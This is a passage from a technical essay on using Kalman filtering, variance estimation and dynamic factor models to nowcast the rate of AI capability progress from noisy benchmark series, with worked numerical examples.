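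$$V_m^-=V_m+2V_{mr}+V_r,\qquad V_{mr}^-=V_{mr}+V_r,\qquad V_r^-=V_r+\sigma_\zeta^2.$$

The comparison gives the innovation $v$, its variance $S$ and the two gains:

$$v=y-\hat m^-,\qquad S=V_m^-+\sigma_\varepsilon^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{V_m^-}{S},\qquad \beta=\frac{V_{mr}^-}{S}.$$

The update is then

$$\hat m=\hat m^-+\alpha v,\qquad \hat r=\hat r^-+\beta v,$$
$$V_m=(1-\alpha)V_m^-,\qquad V_{mr}=(1-\alpha)V_{mr}^-,\qquad V_r=V_r^--\beta V_{mr}^-.$$

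The level gain $\alpha$ is the variance of the predicted level divided by the sum of that variance and the reading's variance, so a more precise reading moves the level estimate more. The slope gain $\beta$ replaces the numerator with the covariance between the errors in the predicted level and slope. If that covariance were zero, a reading would not change the estimated growth rate.

The variances don't depend on the readings, so anyone who knows $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, $\sigma_\zeta^2$ and the dates of the readings can calculate how precise the nowcast will be before seeing any data.

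To start the filter, Lee and colleagues set the level to the first usable reading and the slope to zero, with a starting variance equal to $\sigma_\zeta^2$. A starting slope of zero is reasonable for an epidemic, which may be growing or shrinking, but it would be a mistake for an AI index that has been rising for years. If $\sigma_\zeta^2$ is tiny, the filter's slope estimate will stay near zero for a long time. The usual alternative is a diffuse prior, which gives both starting values a very large variance so that the first two readings effectively set them.

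### How the gains settle

If readings come at regular intervals with the same error variance, the gains soon stop changing. Engineers call a filter with these two fixed gains an alpha-beta filter. Solving the equations above with each variance equal to its value a month earlier gives the fixed gains.

Since $\alpha=V_m^-/(V_m^-+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, the updated level variance is $V_m=\alpha\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $S=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(1-\alpha)$. The updated covariance is $V_{mr}=\beta\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Three conditions remain.

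For the slope variance, what the update removes, $\beta V_{mr}^-=\beta^2S$, must equal what the prediction adds, $\sigma_\zeta^2$. Hence

$$q=\frac{\sigma_\zeta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\beta^2}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the covariance, $V_{mr}^-=V_{mr}+V_r$ becomes $\beta\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(1-\alpha)=\beta\sigma_\varepsilon^2+V_r$, which gives the error variance of the rate:

$$V_r=\frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

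For the level, substituting these results into $V_m^-=V_m+2V_{mr}+V_r$ and multiplying by $(1-\alpha)/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ leaves $\alpha^2=2\beta(1-\alpha)+\alpha\beta$, so

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha^2}{2-\alpha}.$$

Choosing $\alpha$ therefore fixes everything else. With $\alpha=0.4$, the slope gain is $0.16/1.6=0.1$ and $q$ is $0.01/0.6=1/60$. The error variance of the rate is $0.4\times0.1\times4/0.6=0.267$, so its standard deviation is 0.516 points a month, or 6.2 points a year. With $\alpha=0.2$, the slope gain is 0.022 and the standard deviation falls to about 1.8 points a year.

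| Level gain $\alpha$ | Slope gain $\beta$ | $1/q$ | Yearly drift the model assumes (points a year) | Error in the estimated rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 32,490 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 1,620 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 250 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 60 | 10.7 | 6.2 |

The last two columns are standard deviations. With $\alpha=0.2$, $1/q$ is almost exactly the 1,600 that economists use, though their data are quarterly rather than monthly.

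The filter with $\alpha=0.2$ is precise because its model assumes that the rate changes little, so the table doesn't show that a lower gain is better. Under that model, a doubling of the rate from 15 to 30 points within a year would be a change of about seven standard deviations, which practically rules it out. With $\alpha=0.4$, the same doubling would be an unremarkable change of 1.4 standard deviations, but the two-standard-deviation band for a true rate of 15 runs from about 3 to 27. A filter whose model allows for a doubling can't measure the current rate very well from one noisy monthly series. How quickly each filter would detect such a change has to be calculated separately.

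### Three readings by hand

Suppose the filter starts with the correct level, 150, and the correct slope, 1.25 points a month, and uses the steady gains for $\alpha=0.4$. The true levels in the next three months are 151.25, 152.50 and 153.75. The tester's errors are +2, −1 and +2.

| Month | Reading | Predicted level | Innovation | Updated level | Updated slope (per month) | Rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
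| 1 | 153.25 | 151.25 | +2.00 | 152.05 | 1.45 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 151.50 | 153.50 | −2.00 | 152.70 | 1.25 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 155.75 | 153.95 | +1.80 | 154.67 | 1.43 | 17.2 |

In month 1, the prediction is $150+1.25=151.25$ and the reading is 2 points higher. The filter raises the level by $0.4\times2=0.8$ and the slope by $0.1\times2=0.2$, so the next prediction is $152.05+1.45=153.50$. The next reading is 2 points below that, so the slope returns to 1.25.

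Taken alone, the change between the first two readings implies a rate of −21 points a year, and the change between the last two implies 51. The filter's estimates stay between 15 and 17.4. With $\alpha=0.2$, the same readings give rates of 15.5, 15.1 and 15.6, all within 0.7 points of the true rate. The true rate is constant in this example, which favours the slower filter.

The variances are consistent with these gains. After each update, the level variance is 1.6, the covariance 0.4 and the slope variance 0.267. The prediction step changes them to 2.667, 0.667 and 0.333. The innovation variance is then $2.667+4=6.667$, and the gains are $2.667/6.667=0.4$ and $0.667/6.667=0.1$. The filtered level has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 2 for a single reading. Lee and colleagues prove that, under the model, the filtered level is always at least as precise as the latest reading.

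### Estimating the variances

The example has assumed that both variances are known. For a real index, each reading's measurement error variance might come from the index's own uncertainty estimates. Lee and colleagues similarly estimate a separate error variance for each day by resampling their test data. Nobody publishes the variance of changes in the true rate, so it has to be estimated from the series itself.

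The standard method is maximum likelihood. Hamaker and Berkhout describe the procedure as a loop: pick trial values for the unknown parameters, run the filter through the whole series, score its predictions, and repeat with new values until the score stops improving. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$\ell=-\frac12\sum_t\left(\ln S_t+\frac{v_t^2}{S_t}\right).$$

The first term penalises high predicted uncertainty, while the second penalises innovations that are large relative to that uncertainty, and so favours higher predicted uncertainty.

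For the three readings above, the score is −3.69 with $\alpha=0.4$ and −3.36 with $\alpha=0.2$. The data are $e^{0.33}\approx1.4$ times as likely under the slower filter ($\alpha=0.2$), which is almost no evidence for preferring it. The difference grows slowly as readings are added, because the likelihood depends on predictions one month ahead, which are a weak test of the rate.

### Why the slope variance often comes out as zero

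With short series, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the slope variance is often exactly zero, even when the true rate has changed. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem.

A series can bend away from a straight line because its true growth rate changes or because of measurement error. Maximum likelihood in effect compares the bend in the data with the average bend that measurement error alone would produce, and attributes any excess to changes in the growth rate. If the data bend less than that average, the best-fitting slope variance would be negative. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero.

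In a short series, most of the evidence is in one number, the size of the overall bow in the curve (several finer wiggles add a little). When only measurement error is present, this number follows a normal distribution around zero, and the square of such a number is below its own average about 68% of the time. For the example with a diffuse start and a known reading error of 2 points, the chance of an estimate of exactly zero is approximately:

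| True yearly drift (points a year) | 15 monthly readings | 30 monthly readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% |
| 2.1 (matches $\alpha=0.2$) | 66% | 51% |
| 10.7 (matches $\alpha=0.4$) | 45% | 11% |

With 15 readings, it is hard to tell a drift of 2 points in the growth rate from no drift. Even when the rate typically moves by 10.7 points in a year, which is large for an average of 15, the estimated drift is zero nearly half the time.

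An estimate of zero turns the filter back into a fixed straight line. Its slope gain at the 24th reading is only 0.01, so a surprise of 3 points would change the estimated rate by about 0.4 points a year. The stated error would be 0.7 points and still shrinking. Anyone looking for acceleration would be using a model that assumes a constant rate and reports a very narrow error band.

The problem also affects long series. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) uses 195 quarters of U.S. growth in GDP per person. Although growth averaged 2.75% a year in the 1950s and 0.62% in the early 1990s, one version of maximum likelihood estimated the variance of the trend as exactly zero, which makes trend growth 1.8% throughout the period.

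How the likelihood treats the starting value strongly affects how often the trend shocks are estimated to be zero. *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component* (Shephard and Harvey, 1990) had already shown this for a model with a drifting level and no slope. In Stock and Watson's simulations with 500 observations and trend shocks 1% as large as the noise, maximum likelihood estimated the size of the trend shocks as exactly zero in 65% of samples when it estimated the starting value as a free parameter, but in only 35% with a diffuse prior. Switching to a diffuse prior is therefore the easiest improvement available, and the percentages in the table above already include it.

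For a nowcast of AI progress, it matters a good deal whether a variance is very small or zero. After 30 readings, the error in the estimated rate is about 0.5 points a year if the drift is zero and 1.8 if the drift is only 2.1 points. Buncic thinks economists worry too much about pile-up, which in his view matters only when someone has to make this distinction. He is surely right when the goal is to predict next month's index.

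### Median-unbiased estimation

Stock and Watson's remedy starts with a test for whether the trend has changed. One test splits the series at every date in the middle 70% of the sample, compares average growth before and after each split, and keeps the largest test statistic. They simulated thousands of artificial series for each of many possible trend variances and recorded the median test statistic for each variance. The estimate is the variance whose median matches the statistic from the real data. By construction, it is too high about as often as it is too low, whereas the two maximum-likelihood estimators are usually too low when the true variance is small.

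For U.S. growth, the method gave trend shocks with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.13 percentage points a quarter, depending on which of six tests was used. The largest estimate implies that trend growth fell by about 0.9 points between the 1950s and the 1990s. But its 90% interval ran from 0 to 0.62, which includes both a constant trend and one that swings by several points. When Buncic repeated the exercise on newer data for the same years, the maximum likelihood estimate and all four median-unbiased estimates he computed were zero.

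An AI index needs some extra care. Stock and Watson published a lookup table so that others could skip the simulations, and Buncic stresses that it is valid only for models in local-level form, meaning a slowly drifting average plus noise. Monthly growth in the smooth trend model doesn't have this form. It equals

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=r_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

so a reading that is 2 points too high makes one month's growth 2 points too high and the next month's 2 points too low. Over a long period these errors cancel almost completely. The table, however, measures the trend shocks relative to the long-run noise in growth, which here is zero, so it has no entry that would apply.

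Using median-unbiased estimation on the wrong model can produce a trend that doesn't exist. Buncic examined a model that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses to estimate the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. The original procedure used median-unbiased estimation to set a ratio that controls how much one hidden component can drift. Correcting the procedure cut the estimated ratio from 0.030 to 0.0008. When Buncic applied the original procedure to simulated data with no drift in that component, the estimated ratio still averaged up to 0.029.

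The sound approach for an AI series is to redo the simulations with its actual release dates and measurement errors, and to run many of them. Even the 5,000 simulations behind the published table left considerable error, according to TomDoan's post *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, which accompanies code that replicates the paper.

Such an estimator would help only a little with AI data. If it used the same measure of bend as before and the true yearly drift were 2.1 points, it would still return zero in about 49% of samples of 15 readings and 36% of samples of 30. With a drift of 10.7 points, it would return zero in about 31% and 6% of those samples. It is also inefficient when the drift is large. In Stock and Watson's comparison, maximum likelihood with a diffuse prior then needed far fewer observations for the same accuracy. The method's interval is probably more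 useful than its point estimate. With 15 readings, the interval would almost always include zero and would often include very large drifts too.

### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over the possible drifts and updates it with the likelihood. The result is a distribution instead of a single value, and it can't put all its probability on zero unless the prior does. The calculation is routine, and a simple grid of values is enough when only one or two variances are unknown. Koop and Van Dijk (2000) used both random sampling and deterministic numerical integration for state-space models of economic series.

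A forecaster might begin with equal odds on the three cases in the table above: no drift, 2.1 points and 10.7 points. If the data then bend exactly as much as measurement error alone would bend them on average, maximum likelihood estimates the drift as zero.

| Yearly drift | Before any data | After 15 readings | After 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% | 48% |
| 2.1 points | 33% | 35% | 43% |
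| 10.7 points | 33% | 29% | 9% |

Fifteen readings tell the forecaster little about the size of the drift. Thirty make a large drift unlikely but can't distinguish a small drift from none. Averaging the error variances across the three cases gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for the rate after 30 readings, compared with 0.5 for the fixed line that maximum likelihood would select. The wider band is more realistic because it includes the uncertainty about how much the rate can change. It would be slightly wider if it also included the differences between the three estimates of the rate.

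With only 15 readings, the error bands depend heavily on the prior, so two forecasters with different priors will publish different bands from the same data. Fixing the drift at zero doesn't avoid this, because it is also a prior, and an extreme one. A sensible compromise is to state the prior as a yearly drift in index points, which a reader can judge, and to show the nowcast under two or three alternative priors.

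Intervals that ignore uncertainty about the variances can be too narrow. Lee and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals as if the estimated variances were exact. In simulations with a known infection rate, the intervals covered the true rate less than 95% of the time on some days, which they attribute partly to bias from smoothing. Bands calculated the same way around an AI nowcast would probably be too narrow as well.

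### Filtered and smoothed estimates

The filter's estimate for a given month uses only the readings up to that month. Once later readings are in, a second pass can go backwards through the series and revise the earlier estimates. The result is the smoothed estimate. For the last month $T$ the two are identical, and for each earlier month the smoother applies

$$\hat x_{t|T}=\hat x_{t|t}+J_t\left(\hat x_{t+1|T}-\hat x_{t+1|t}\right),$$

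where $\hat x$ stands for the level and slope together and $\hat x_{t|s}$ is the estimate for month $t$ from readings up to month $s$. The bracket is the amount by which later data changed the picture of the following month. The matrix $J_t$, which comes from the filter's variances, determines how much of that change to pass back.

In the example with $\alpha=0.4$, each month's slope moves by 0.1 times the revision to the next month's level plus 0.6 times the revision to its slope. Going back from month 3, the rates become:

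| Month | Filtered rate (points a year) | Smoothed rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The filter's real-time estimates of the rate rose, fell and rose again, while the smoothed estimates are almost flat. In month 2 the smoothed estimate is further from the true rate of 15 than the filtered one, because it is also influenced by the high reading in month 3.

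On average, smoothing roughly halves the error in the rate well inside a long series, from 6.2 to 3.0 points a year with $\alpha=0.4$ and from 1.8 to 0.9 with $\alpha=0.2$. When the gain is high, most of the improvement comes quickly. At $\alpha=0.4$, three further readings cut the error to about 4.0 and six cut it to 3.1. Lee and colleagues found that filtering and smoothing gave nearly indistinguishable infection levels on most days at Ohio State. But a level is much easier to estimate than a slope, so their result doesn't imply that the two methods would give similar rates.

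Only the filtered estimate is available in real time, so a chart of past progress drawn from smoothed values makes the method look about twice as precise as it is for the current rate. A single run of unusual data can also distort the filtered rate. In the model that Buncic examined, the fall in GDP during the 2008 financial crisis pulled the filtered estimate of trend growth down for many quarters afterwards, although he estimates that growth in the expansion that followed was only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than in the one before the crisis. One exceptional AI model could have the opposite effect on an AI index, making the estimated growth rate too high.

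Estimating the variances from the full series also lets later readings affect the filter's estimates for earlier dates, even though the filter runs forward through the data. Lee and colleagues avoid this by re-estimating the variances each day from the data available up to then. By day 102, the end of their series, their estimate of the slope variance had fallen to the lowest value their program allowed, which they treat as zero.

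## Combining several series into one common growth rate

With one monthly reading and an error of 2 points, a filter that allows for large changes in the rate can measure it only to within about 6 points a year. Other series also track AI capability, and if they all follow the same underlying progress, pooling them should reduce the noise. Economists pool series with a dynamic factor model, which divides each series into a part it shares with the others and a part of its own.

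### The model

Mosley, Chan and Gibberd (2023), in *sparseDFM*, write the standard model as two equations:

$$X_t=\Lambda F_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad F_t=AF_{t-1}+u_t$$

$X_t$ contains all the series in period $t$. $F_t$ contains one or a few common factors, and $A$ describes how they carry over from one period to the next. Each loading in the matrix $\Lambda$ measures how strongly one series responds to one factor. The idiosyncratic components in $\epsilon_t$ are what the factors don't explain, such as measurement errors or a shock to a single industry. This is a state-space model with the factors as its latent state, so the Kalman filter applies as before.

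For AI, the smooth trend from the single-series filter can serve as the factor:

$$y_{i,t}=\mu_i+\lambda_i m_t+u_{i,t},\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+r_{t-1},\qquad r_t=r_{t-1}+\zeta_t$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the value of series $i$ in month $t$, $m_t$ is the shared level and $r_t$ is the shared progress rate. Each series has its own intercept $\mu_i$, loading $\lambda_i$ and idiosyncratic component $u_{i,t}$. The model should allow $u_{i,t}$ to persist, for example as $u_{i,t}=\phi_i u_{i,t-1}+\eta_{i,t}$, because a coding benchmark may run ahead of the other series for months after labs train on similar tasks.

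Suppose the ECI has a loading of 1, and the other series is the time horizon in doublings. By the conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a year of progress is about 15 ECI points or 2.9 doublings, so the horizon's loading is about 0.2 doublings per point. If series $i$ has an error with standard deviation $s_i$, independent of the others, then the best estimate of the level from one date's readings is

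$$\hat m=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,(y_i-\mu_i)/s_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2/s_i^2},\qquad \operatorname{var}(\hat m)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2/s_i^2}.$$

A series gets a lot of weight if it responds strongly to the factor and has a small error. Time horizons at the frontier currently add little because they are so imprecise. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies an error of about 0.93 doublings, equivalent to 4.6 ECI points. Combined with an ECI reading that has an error of 2 points, that horizon gets 16% of the weight and cuts the error in the level from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

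### Growth rates or a drifting trend

The common factor in an economic nowcast usually measures how far growth is above or below its average, not the long-run growth rate itself. Economists convert the series to growth rates and subtract each one's average, and the model pulls the factor back towards zero. If 80% of a deviation remains after each month, only 7% remains after a year. This is reasonable for a business cycle, but for AI it would amount to assuming that the rate of progress always returns to its historical average, which a nowcast is supposed to check.

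Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017), in *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth*, dropped this assumption for the American economy. Their model keeps the cyclical factor $f_t$ but lets the average growth rate drift as well:

$$y_t=c_t+\Lambda f_t+u_t$$

For GDP and consumption, $c_t$ is a shared long-run growth rate $g_t$, which follows a random walk. Every other series has a constant average. Consumption shares the trend because households adjust their spending more to lasting changes in income than to temporary ones. Investment has a different long-run trend because of technical change in capital goods.

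Estimated long-run growth peaked at about 3.5% in 2000 and fell to about 2% (90% interval 1.5% to 2.5%) by early 2015. Most of the decline came before the recession of 2007–2009. A model that ignored the decline would have overestimated growth by about 1 percentage point on average from 2009 to 2015.

The rate of AI progress corresponds to $g_t$, so the factor in the AI model is a drifting trend. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had data going back to 1947 to tell cycles from trends, but AI series cover only a few years. The AI model above therefore has no cyclical factor and leaves temporary movements, such as a burst of releases in one quarter, to the idiosyncratic components.

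It also uses levels instead of growth rates, because subtracting each reading from the next would only add noise that the filter would have to remove.

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues think that wrongly tying a series to the common trend is much riskier than wrongly leaving it out. For AI, this is a good reason to let only direct measures of capability share the trend, because prices and revenue have their own long-run trends.

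### Fixing the scale and the sign

As with the ECI, the data can't determine the zero or the unit of the factor's scale. They can't determine its sign either, because reversing the signs of $m_t$ and every loading leaves the predictions unchanged.

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues set the cyclical factor's scale and sign by fixing GDP's loading on it at 1. Principal components analysis, which builds factors as weighted averages of the series, requires the squared loadings to average 1 but does not determine the sign. *One Capability or Many?* chooses each factor's sign so that the factor correlates positively with a model's average score, because flipping the signs would invite the opposite interpretation of the same result. In a nowcast, a flipped sign would make a speed-up look like a slowdown.

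The simplest choice for AI is to fix the ECI's loading at 1, so that $r_t$ is in ECI points per month. Using another series as the reference would multiply every value of $r_t$ by the same number and leave slope ratios unchanged. The reference should be a long and fairly precise series, since every other loading is relative to it.

If each series also has its own constant drift $d_i$ on top of the common trend, the level of the common growth rate can't be determined from the data, because adding 1 to the common rate and subtracting $\lambda_i$ from each drift gives exactly the same fit. Changes in the common rate can still be estimated, but estimating the rate itself requires assuming that the series have no drifts of their own.

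With two or more factors, the factors can also be rotated into one another in infinitely many ways without changing the fit. *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (2026) credits Geweke and Zhou (1996) with an efficient method that removes this freedom by constraining the signs and order of the loadings. The analyst then has to choose which series come first, and the interpretation of the factors depends on that choice.

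### Three ways to estimate it

Giannone and colleagues' GDP nowcast uses a method that Mosley and colleagues describe in two stages, with principal components first and a filter second.

1. Standardise the growth rates and fill any gaps.
2. Compute the correlations between the series. The main direction in which they vary together (the first eigenvector) gives the loadings, and the weighted average of the series with those weights gives a rough factor.
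3. Regress the rough factor on its own past value to estimate its dynamics, and compute the variance of whatever is left over in each series.
4. Treat all these parameters as known and run the Kalman filter and smoother to re-estimate the factor.

Reichlin, Doz and Giannone (2011), in *A two-step estimator for large approximate dynamic factor models*, proved that the two-step estimator converges on the true factors when the number of series is large, but there are only twelve series here. The gaps in the data are also a problem, because the *sparseDFM* software fills a missing value at the end of a series from the series' median. The parameters for AI would therefore depend partly on the assumption that recent growth was typical.

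**The EM algorithm.** Banbura and Modugno (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models*, adapted this older method to datasets with any pattern of gaps and to idiosyncratic components that persist. It starts from the principal components estimates and alternates between two steps until the likelihood stops improving:

1. In the expectation step, the Kalman smoother estimates the factor and its uncertainty from all the data, using the current parameters.
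2. In the maximisation step, a set of regressions re-estimates the parameters, allowing for the fact that the factor is itself uncertain.

The factor and parameter estimates now update each other, whereas the two-stage method estimates the parameters only once. But this is still maximum likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the trend's variance tends to be zero in short samples. The algorithm approaches zero in smaller and smaller steps without reaching it, so the stopping rule can leave the variance at a small positive value that depends on where the algorithm started.

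EM normally assumes that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated across series. Doz, Giannone and Reichlin, in *A Quasi Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, show that violations of this assumption matter little when there are many series and the sample is long. AI data have too few series and too short a sample to meet these conditions.

**Bayesian sampling.** The usual method is a Gibbs sampler, which draws each group of unknowns at random from its distribution given all the others. *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations* (2023) gives the basic cycle of loadings, idiosyncratic variances and factors. For the AI model it would be:

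1. Draw a complete path for the level and the rate, using the Kalman filter forwards and a random pass backwards.
2. Draw each series' intercept and loading from a regression on that path, combined with a prior.
3. Draw each idiosyncratic variance and persistence from the leftover movements.
4. Draw the variance of the trend from the changes in the rate along the path.

The draws collected over thousands of cycles describe the joint uncertainty about all the unknowns. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues ran 7,000 cycles and discarded the first 2,000.

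Step 2 is the most helpful one for short series. Suppose the analyst expects a coding benchmark to have a loading of 1, give or take 0.3, while its few readings suggest 1.6, give or take 0.6. Weighting each by its precision gives

$$\frac{1/0.3^2\times1+1/0.6^2\times1.6}{1/0.3^2+1/0.6^2}\approx1.12.$$

A model of 12 AI series with one common trend has 48 parameters: 12 intercepts, 11 free loadings, 12 idiosyncratic variances, 12 persistence coefficients and the variance of the trend. With 15 readings per series, there would be only 180 data points to estimate them from. Bayesian sampling is the best of the three methods here because its priors add information that such short series lack. Principal components can supply starting values, and a comparison with EM estimates can show how much the priors matter. General-purpose priors often pull the loadings towards zero, which makes little sense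 for benchmarks. It is better to put the series in comparable units and centre the priors for the loadings on 1.

The prior on the trend can't simply come from economics either. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues chose one under which long-run growth typically moves by 0.4 percentage points in ten years, an eighth of its postwar average of 3.2%. For an index that gains 15 points a year, the equivalent prior would have that rate typically change by about 0.6 points from one year to the next. That is nearly as little as the slowest filter in the single-series example allows, and it would practically rule out a doubling of the rate.

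### Ability first, or everything at once

With benchmark data, model abilities also have to be estimated from the scores. One approach estimates the abilities first, as the ECI does, and then filters them. The other estimates the abilities and the trend together. It assumes that each score depends on the model's ability, and that each ability is the sum of the trend at the model's release date, a gap for its company, and a deviation specific to the model.

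The two-stage design has the advantage that its first stage uses no information about time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses neither release dates nor computing power in its fit, and the frontier is still close to a straight line. In a joint fit, part of that straightness might come from the assumed trend. The joint design is better for a new model with three or four scores, because the trend helps estimate its ability. It is only slightly more complex, since the trend adds only a few free parameters to the ability model's existing total of about 250.

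Some indirect evidence favours modelling abilities and their causes together. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. When they regressed raw scores on model size, the effect of size had a reliability of only 0.53, meaning that it varied between architectures, contributors and other groups by nearly as much as its average. When they estimated a general ability and its dependence on size in one model, controlling for such groups, the reliability was 0.97. But they had individual answers from thousands of models and studied size instead of time.

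In the two-stage design, the second stage has to know how uncertain the first was. For model $j$, released in month $t_j$,

$$\hat C_j=m_{t_j}+e_j,\qquad \operatorname{var}(e_j)=s_j^2+\tau^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the error in the estimated ability and $\tau$ is the real scatter of models around the trend. Leaving out $s_j$ makes the filter overreact to the newest models, which have the fewest scores. In the single-series example with $\alpha=0.4$, a reading 5 points above its prediction raises the annual rate by 6 points if its total error is 2. If the error is 5, the same reading should raise the rate by only 1.4 points.

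Errors in the ability estimates are correlated, because a misjudged benchmark shifts the estimate for every model scored on it. The filter therefore needs the covariances between the errors as well as their variances. The error bars in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* don't supply the covariances, because they come from varying one model's ability at a time.

The other correction concerns abilities that the first stage has already pulled towards an average. Suppose a new model's scores point to 160 with an error of 5, and the first stage combines them with a prior of 150, also with an error of 5. It reports 155 with an error of 3.5. If the filter takes this as a raw reading, it pulls the model towards the trend a second time and may hide a real jump. Subtracting the prior's precision recovers the original evidence:

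$$\frac{1}{12.5}-\frac{1}{25}=\frac{1}{25},\qquad 25\left(\frac{155}{12.5}-\frac{150}{25}\right)=160.$$

A two-stage estimate with both corrections would match the joint one if the errors were exactly normal, so two stages are good enough for models with many scores. The joint fit is worth the extra work for the latest few releases, which matter most to a nowcast.

### One common rate, or the passage of time

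A one-factor model perfectly fits any set of series that rise in straight lines. If the ECI gains 15 points a year and the time horizon gains 2.9 doublings, a constant rate fits both, with loadings of 1 and about 0.2. A child's height, rising 6 centimetres a year, would fit with a loading of 0.4, even though it is unrelated to AI. A strong common factor in the levels of AI benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence of a common rate.

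Several researchers have tested how much of the common factor reflects a shared time trend. They regress each benchmark on release date and repeat the factor analysis on the residuals. If the factor reflected only that trend, it would disappear.

*One Capability or Many?* used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covers 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. Of these, 96 had all twelve scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, so the main analyses use small subsets with complete data.

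| Analysis | Complete data | First factor's share | Share after removing release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 models | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 models | 93% | 81% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, main analysis | 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, one row per model | 89 models | 90.2% | 66.1% |

Krakauer reports shares of total variance, while *One Capability or Many?* reports shares of the variance that the benchmarks have in common across three factors, so the levels aren't comparable. A dominant factor remains in every case, though the size of the drop in its share is uncertain.

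In Krakauer's data, the share of variance in scores explained by release date ranges from 47% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, to 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This shared dependence on release date would by itself produce a correlation of 0.58 between the two benchmarks.

The part that remains, though, mostly reflects differences between models of the same age. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones do better on nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size. *One Capability or Many?* reports that removing the effect of size in Kearns's work cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size informs capabilities and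 capabilities inform scores. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than existing methods based on size.

Removing the effect of the date from the scores also removes the progress that a nowcast is meant to measure. *One Capability or Many?* states that the part of the scores that moves with the date includes real progress. The adjusted factor shows that benchmarks measure something in common among models of the same period, but it doesn't show whether the benchmarks' growth rates change together.

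A better test would give each series its own constant drift, so that the common factor can pick up only shared departures from those drifts. The variance of those departures is the evidence for a common rate. One could also leave a series out and check whether the others predict when its growth speeds up or slows down. For example, if the ECI's slope rises by half, the time horizon's growth rate should rise from 2.9 to about 4.4 doublings a year at around the same time. None of these studies ran such a test.

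Krakauer looked at whether the structure changes over time. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. A second component then appeared to separate tests of long reasoning from tests of broad recall. However, the later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the second factor. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, and they share a total of 4 on the usual scale. They average 1.33, so the common rule of keeping any component above 1 means very little.

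Other patterns in the same data are partly a result of arithmetic. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, their residuals must add up to about zero, so the average correlation between them will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations are more interesting, such as those between competition maths and graduate science (+0.59) and between school maths and coding (+0.53).

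*One Capability or Many?* kept only factors that exceeded what random data of the same size would produce, which left one. The first factor scored 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second scored 0.91 against 1.57. Three factors still predicted held-out benchmarks of professional work slightly better than a single index did, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 instead of 0.77, but the single index did better with another family of prediction methods. Hardy and colleagues tested six structures on individual questions. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, but all six structures left some dependence between questions unexplained.

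One common trend therefore looks like a fair first approximation, provided that each series can also deviate from it for a while, as the persistent idiosyncratic components in the AI model allow. If reasoning and recall are separate factors, a single rate would be an average of two different rates, and its value would depend on how many series of each kind the analyst included.

### Why more series add less than they seem to

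If $n$ series have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

is the number of independent series that would be equally precise. With a correlation of 0.5, three series are worth $3/(1+2\times0.5)=1.5$. Adding more helps only up to a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

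| Error correlation | 3 series | 12 series | Any number of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

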